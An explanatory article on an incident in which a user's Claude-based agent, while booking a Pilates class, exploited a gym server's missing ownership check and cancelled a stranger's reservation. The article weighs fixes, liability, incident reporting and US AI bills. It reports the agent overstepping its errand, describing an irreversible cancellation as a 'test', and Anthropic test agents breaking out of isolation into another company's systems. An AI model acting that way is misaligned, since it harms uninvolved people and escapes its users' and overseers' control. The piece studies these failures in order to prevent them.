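Security specialists have compared the gym's flaw to a common one called broken object-level authorisation, according to Gulf News' *An AI agent helped its user play the system*. An object here is a stored record, such as a reservation. Authentication establishes who a member is when she logs in, and authorisation is the separate step of deciding what she may do.

Suppose member 88 has logged in and her program sends the message "cancel reservation 4127". A secure server looks up the reservation, finds that it belongs to member 52, and refuses. A server with the flaw checks only that the sender has logged in, then deletes the record. The guide *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* recommends that servers take the sender's identity from the login session, not from the message, and check permission on every request. It also recommends random record numbers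 that nobody can guess, but these only hide the flaw and wouldn't help if the waiting list showed the numbers.

Engineers have long known about this flaw. An editor recalls in SANS's *US and Australian Government Agencies Urge Check Web App Access Permissions* (2023) that OWASP, which publishes lists of common security flaws, had it in its top ten for many years as "insecure direct object reference" and merged it into a broader category in 2017. It also comes first in OWASP's separate list for APIs, which ISACA's *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10* describes. In July 2023 Australian and American agencies issued a joint warning, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, whose examples include a 2019 breach that exposed more than 800 million personal financial files.

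The flaw persists because no standard component can remove it. Only the people who build a booking system know that a member may cancel her own reservation while a manager may cancel anyone's, and they have to write that rule into every kind of request. The agencies advise them to refuse requests by default and allow only legitimate ones.

If the server had checked who owned a booking before cancelling it, the stranger would have kept their place, whatever was wrong with the agent. That check would not have stopped the early bookings, which were in Bird's own name, so the server also needed to check the date. Repairing this supplier's software would not protect people using other websites. IBTimes UK implies that the supplier has since fixed the flaw, but the supplier has not confirmed this.

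Agents make it riskier to leave such flaws unfixed, because the flaws can now be exploited without anyone deciding to attack. Bird never decided to attack the gym, and few people would. According to the 2023 warning, attackers could already find and exploit these flaws quickly and at scale with automated tools.

Some invented figures illustrate the difference. Suppose a supplier's software serves 200,000 gym members, and one in 50,000 has the skill and inclination to cancel other people's bookings in a given year. If each of the four incidents costs $50 to sort out, the total is $200, and a supplier that counts only that cost will put off a $2,000 repair. Now suppose 10,000 members use agents, and one agent in 100 exploits the flaw during the year. About 104 incidents will then cost $5,200, and the repair pays for itself. Even then the supplier may do nothing, because most of the cost falls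 on the gyms and their members.

Agents can also make repairs easier. Bird's agent found the flaw and drafted a report on it, and the agencies recommend that suppliers set up a channel for outsiders to submit such reports. The agent's mistake was in how it tested the flaw. A careful tester with permission would open two accounts and try to use one to cancel a booking made with the other, which would reveal the same flaw without affecting a stranger's booking.

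### What the user could have stopped

Engadget quotes Bird telling ABC News that the episode was "a warning signal to use it responsibly". Using an agent responsibly could mean stating limits in advance or approving risky steps as they come up. Both depend on the model behaving well enough when its user tells it more or watches it more closely.

Stated limits help most when they name the particular shortcut, as they did in the experiments with programming agents, but Bird didn't know there was one to name. With an approval step, he wouldn't have needed to foresee the shortcut, only to recognise a bad step when the harness paused for his approval. He would presumably have refused, since he asked the agent to undo the cancellation as soon as he heard about it.

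It is hard to decide which actions to hold back. Asking before anything irreversible is a natural rule, but if the model decides what counts as irreversible, it may let through exactly the step the user needed to see. The agent called its cancellation a test, and reported "bad news — I can't add them back" only when Bird asked it to undo the change. The harness could instead hold back every cancellation, if it can recognise one. That is easy when the agent uses a tool labelled "cancel", and harder when it writes its own messages to an unfamiliar server.

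A harness that holds back every message that might change something, as a precaution, will send the user many approval requests. If he gets 30 a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, the harmful one arrives about once a month, after hundreds of harmless ones that he has learned to approve without reading. The wording of the requests matters too. Bird would have learned very little from "Send cancellation for reservation 4127?" but everything he needed from "Remove another member from the waiting list?"

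Bird could also have given the agent less access. A login that could make bookings but not cancel them would have been enough for his errand, but the gym would have had to offer one. Limiting access can also make these programs less useful. The Indian Express notes that OpenClaw needs access to all of a user's data and systems to work as a true personal assistant, and that some users have reported agents deleting their emails and entire collections of code.

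### Training for limits nobody stated

Retraining the model makes sense if its earlier training taught it to put results ahead of limits. Of the four responses, only retraining could have protected the stranger both on this website and on thousands of others whose flaws nobody has found.

Trainers could build practice websites with deliberate gaps, such as accepting cancellations that the rules forbid. On these sites, an agent that respects other members will behave differently from one that does whatever the server accepts, so trainers can reward the first and penalise the second.

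The scoring would need care, because an agent can avoid doing anything wrong by refusing to act. A gym manager can legitimately ask an assistant to cancel someone's reservation. Trainers could therefore give the agent the same request twice, once with a manager's login and once with a member's, and reward the cancellation only for the manager. That would teach the agent to check what its user is entitled to do, which matters more than teaching it to avoid cancellations.

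This kind of training still depends on which situations the trainers think of. A model that has learned to respect queues may not have learned to respect private documents. Trainers can check for this by leaving whole categories, such as hospital appointments, out of training and testing the model on them afterwards. The model may also behave well only on sites that look like practice, which is harder to rule out because models sometimes notice that they are being tested.

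Better training at one company also doesn't change other companies' models, and OpenClaw can run several of them. A developer has some control over where its own model is used, and restricting that use limits exposure without changing how the model behaves. In April, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use Claude directly through outside harnesses such as OpenClaw, although it appears to have left other routes open.

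### A crime without a criminal

Australia's federal computer offences are in Part 10.7 of the Criminal Code, which Parliament added through the *Cybercrime Act 2001*. The *Criminal Code Act 1995* (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 2026) gives the text in force on 18 February, about two months before the gym case. Two of the offences best fit the cancellation.

Section 477.2 applies to a person who causes a modification of data that they know is unauthorised, and who is reckless about whether it will impair access to data or the data's reliability, security or operation. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison. Section 478.1 applies to a person who intentionally causes access to restricted data, or modification of it, that they know is unauthorised. The maximum penalty is two years in prison.

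Acting through an AI agent makes little difference to the physical side of these offences. Removing data counts as modifying it. A modification is unauthorised if the person causing it is not entitled to do so, and Bird was not entitled to cancel another member's reservation. A person causes a modification if their conduct "substantially contributes to it", and a computer may bring it about indirectly. Bird set up the agent, let it act for him at the gym and asked about moving up the list, so a prosecutor could argue that he caused the cancellation.

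Unlike section 477.2, section 478.1 covers only "restricted" data, which means data that an access control system limits access to. If the gym's server let any member reach every reservation, a defence lawyer could argue that the supplier's mistake had left the reservations unrestricted.

Knowledge is the main obstacle under both sections. Bird says he learned of the cancellation only after it had happened. He already knew that the agent had found a way round the booking window, so he had some reason to expect more of the same. But section 477.2 requires knowledge of the lack of authority and only recklessness about the damage, which suggests that suspecting an agent might overstep is not enough. All five offences in Part 10.7 of causing unauthorised access, modification or impairment require knowledge. So does a similar offence in Victoria, where the gym is, according to the law firm Criminal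 Solicitors Melbourne's page *Have you been charged with Unauthorised Access*.

Even if the agent knew that the reservation was not Bird's to cancel, that would not help a prosecutor, because the offences apply to "a person" and the law does not treat a program as one. Nothing in Part 10.7 allows a court to add a program's knowledge to its user's conduct. A human assistant who knowingly did the same thing could face charges himself. When an agent does it, somebody's conduct may have caused an unauthorised change that harmed a stranger without anyone being guilty of an offence. Evidence that an agent represents the rules it breaks would matter a great deal to its developer, but it would not make anyone guilty.

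Approval steps would change this. If Bird had read "Remove another member from the waiting list?" and agreed, he would have known what the agent was doing. This gives users a bad incentive to switch approvals off, because the less they know, the less they risk committing an offence. Parliament could weaken that incentive by allowing the conviction of users who were reckless about whether the agent's actions were authorised, but it would then have to decide how much a person must suspect before an ordinary errand becomes a crime.

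### Carelessness, and two meanings of "agent"

Civil law is better suited to harm that nobody intended. In common-law countries such as Australia, someone suing for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. She doesn't have to show that anyone knew the act was unauthorised. More than one party can be negligent.

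| Possible defendant | Did they know of the cancellation when it happened? | What a negligence claim would turn on |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | No, on his account | Whether the early bookings should have made him supervise the agent |
| Developers of OpenClaw | Nothing suggests it | Whether the harness should have paused before such actions |
| Anthropic | Nothing suggests it | Whether it trained and tested the model carefully enough for overreach |
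| Software supplier | Nothing suggests it | Why the server lacked a standard check |

The supplier looks most open to a charge of carelessness, since governments had publicly warned about this flaw nearly three years earlier. But the stranger was a customer of the gym, not the supplier, so she might struggle to prove that the supplier owed her a duty of care. Her loss is a bigger problem, because courts are cautious about compensating purely financial loss in negligence, and losing a place in a queue for a Pilates class is barely a financial loss. Nobody would sue over it, but a cancelled medical appointment that delayed someone's treatment could be different.

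Whether the failure is new also has some practical importance in negligence law, because a reasonable person guards only against harm she could foresee. If software agents have been exploiting gaps in their instructions for decades, a company that sells one will find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen the failure. It has a better defence if it can persuade a court that the failure was unprecedented. The company might therefore prefer to tell a court that the failure is new while reassuring customers that it is an old problem.

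The law of agency is less promising than it seems. Part of its appeal is that it shares the word "agent" with the technology. In law, an agent is a person or company with authority to act for someone else (the principal). Actions within that authority bind the principal, and so can actions that outsiders reasonably believed were within it. Under a related rule, an employer often has to pay for wrongs an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful and knew nothing about them. If Bird had employed a human assistant who cancelled the stranger's booking, the stranger might have had a claim against both Bird and the assistant.

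Under current law, an LLM agent fits neither rule because it is not a legal person. It can't hold authority in the legal sense or commit a wrong for which an employer is liable. Courts are more likely to treat it as a tool and attribute its actions to the user. That works well enough for ordinary bookings, since Bird couldn't reasonably refuse to pay for a class because a program had reserved it, but less well when liability depends on what the user knew or should have expected.

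Lawmakers could extend the employer's rule to people who use AI agents. Victims would then have someone to claim from without proving carelessness, and users would have a reason to choose agents with a good record. But an employer can interview, train and dismiss an assistant, whereas Bird could not inspect how Anthropic had trained its model and could correct it only by writing better messages. Making the developer pay would put the cost on the party best able to change the model's behaviour, but it would also make the developer answer for harnesses it didn't write and websites it has never seen. A negligence rule avoids both problems by holding each party only to what it could reasonably have done, but if everyone was reasonably careful, the victim gets nothing.

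### Two ways to excuse a company

Heidy Khlaaf, quoted by the AI Now Institute, worries that talk of autonomy or intent lets AI companies "absolve themselves of any responsibility". A company can also excuse itself by attributing an incident to operator error, fixing a network setting, and announcing that the problem is over, without changing the model.

That nearly happened at Anthropic, which first concluded that its incidents were mainly operational failures and later withdrew that conclusion. Before it did, the American law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised businesses not to let the conclusion "narrow the governance lesson too far". The firm argued that, whatever the root cause, a business needs to know whether an agent could cause real harm when a supposed boundary doesn't exist, and whether anyone would notice in time.

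Both worries are justified, and they don't conflict. A company that tests dangerous abilities should isolate the test, watch what the agents do and be ready to stop them. It should also find out why they looked for a way out, because the same model may later work for a customer whose tasks require an open connection. Investigators who stop at the fault that is easiest to repair will let their initial description of the failure determine what gets repaired.

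### What an incident report keeps

Official records can settle that question too early. In both the gym case and Anthropic's tests, a Claude model exploited a third party's system that nobody had authorised it to attack, but the OECD incident database gives different causes. It attributes the gym case to someone having "used and misused" the AI system, while its entry on the tests, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, refers to a "malfunction (due to misconfiguration of test environments)".

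Neither description fits well. Bird gave his agent the sort of errand such products are made for, which is not really misuse. A wrongly connected network is a fault in the test, not a malfunction of the model. The entry on Anthropic also lists the AI system's task as "event/anomaly detection", although the models were told to break into computers. The database, whose explanations are AI-generated, is still useful for finding out who was harmed and how, but its labels are not a reliable basis for counting how often agents overstep.

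METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in more depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing those investigations. According to The Decoder, investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were running, how the agents' reasoning changed, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for causes in training and ask whether the developer's planned fix addresses them.

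METR accepts that such work could take weeks or months, so it suggests quicker, narrower inquiries to give the public basic facts. The Pilates class incident doesn't justify months of work, but a short report could record the exact request, the model's version, the permissions in the harness, the messages the server accepted and the result of running the same request again. Those details would keep the important possibilities open, and someone could record them without deciding whether the agent had gone rogue.

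Preserving evidence is difficult when the party that caused the harm holds it. Lowenstein Sandler makes this point about OpenAI and Anthropic, which held the main records of what their models had done. It also claims that the affected companies never detected the intrusions on their own, but Hugging Face did. The firm advises businesses to ask whether their logs would distinguish an agent's intrusion from routine automated traffic, and whether their contracts require AI suppliers to tell them about incidents that reach their systems.

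In the gym case, the evidence was probably scattered. Bird had the conversation, Anthropic may have had the model's text, and the gym's server may have recorded only a valid cancellation. IBTimes UK notes that nothing in Bird's account suggests anyone told the other member why the booking had disappeared. That member has the strongest reason to complain but may be unaware of it.

### What lawmakers have proposed

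Australia's response in August was mostly advice. ASD's notice recommended that users add approval steps and that software makers improve permission checks, two of the four responses. IBTimes UK reported the same month that nobody had announced charges and that no Australian regulator or police force had publicly called the incident an attack.

American lawmakers have concentrated on the largest developers. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal testing programme that would collect data on "adverse AI incidents" (FedScoop, *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*). In June 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill devoted to incident reports (Gladewater Mirror, *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*). Two more bills followed on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on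 Hugging Face (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*; Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*). A fifth bill applies to military suppliers (The Vanguard USA, *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*).

| Bill | Main duty | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Developers give information to a Department of Energy testing programme | Loss of control, scheming, threats to critical infrastructure and several wider social harms |
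| AI Incident Reporting Act (June 2026) | Developers report to the Department of Commerce within seven days | Attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown, theft of a model's weights, certain dangerous capabilities |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Developers publish risk plans, report safety incidents and accept independent verification | The largest and most capable models |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Developers keep the ability to slow or shut down a system | Systems that the government considers capable of catastrophic harm |
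| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (September 2026) | Large Pentagon suppliers report within 72 hours if there is an acute risk to national security | Mainly espionage, theft, sabotage and unauthorised access affecting the suppliers' models |

Some of these definitions depend on why the model acted. To report "scheming", a company first has to decide that its model was scheming, and the Hugging Face agents' aims were still disputed long after the attack. "Attempts to evade human oversight" is easier to apply, since the agents did get out of their isolated environment. But a company that blamed a badly configured test might still conclude that its model had not attempted to evade oversight. Lawmakers would leave less room for this if they required a report whenever a model enters a system whose owner has not agreed to it, and investigators could debate the reason afterwards.

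The kill-switch bill most closely fits the picture of a rogue AI. One of its sponsors, Representative Ted Lieu, warned that powerful systems can "go rogue" or resist human intervention. Companies that ignored an emergency order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. But the power to shut a system down is useful only once somebody has noticed the problem. In July, OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time and failed to do so because it didn't know what they were doing.

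None of the five would likely produce a report on the gym case, which involved a free harness, a small business and a trivial loss. That is reasonable for laws about catastrophic risk, but it means they would yield little evidence about everyday errands, where researchers know least about how agents behave.

The prospects of all these bills are uncertain. Representative Jay Obernolte, who helped write the FRONTIER Act, said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote on a combined package in December. The discussion draft behind it would also override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models, the part that has drawn the most opposition. In October three Democratic senators led by Mark Warner added a risk-management bill, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*.

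The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, while the presidency stays with the Republicans. Bills that Congress has not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for rules on the most advanced models, but expects divided government to make their scope and timing hard to predict (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote on 1 December that the shape of any federal legislation was still unclear and that the states might act sooner.
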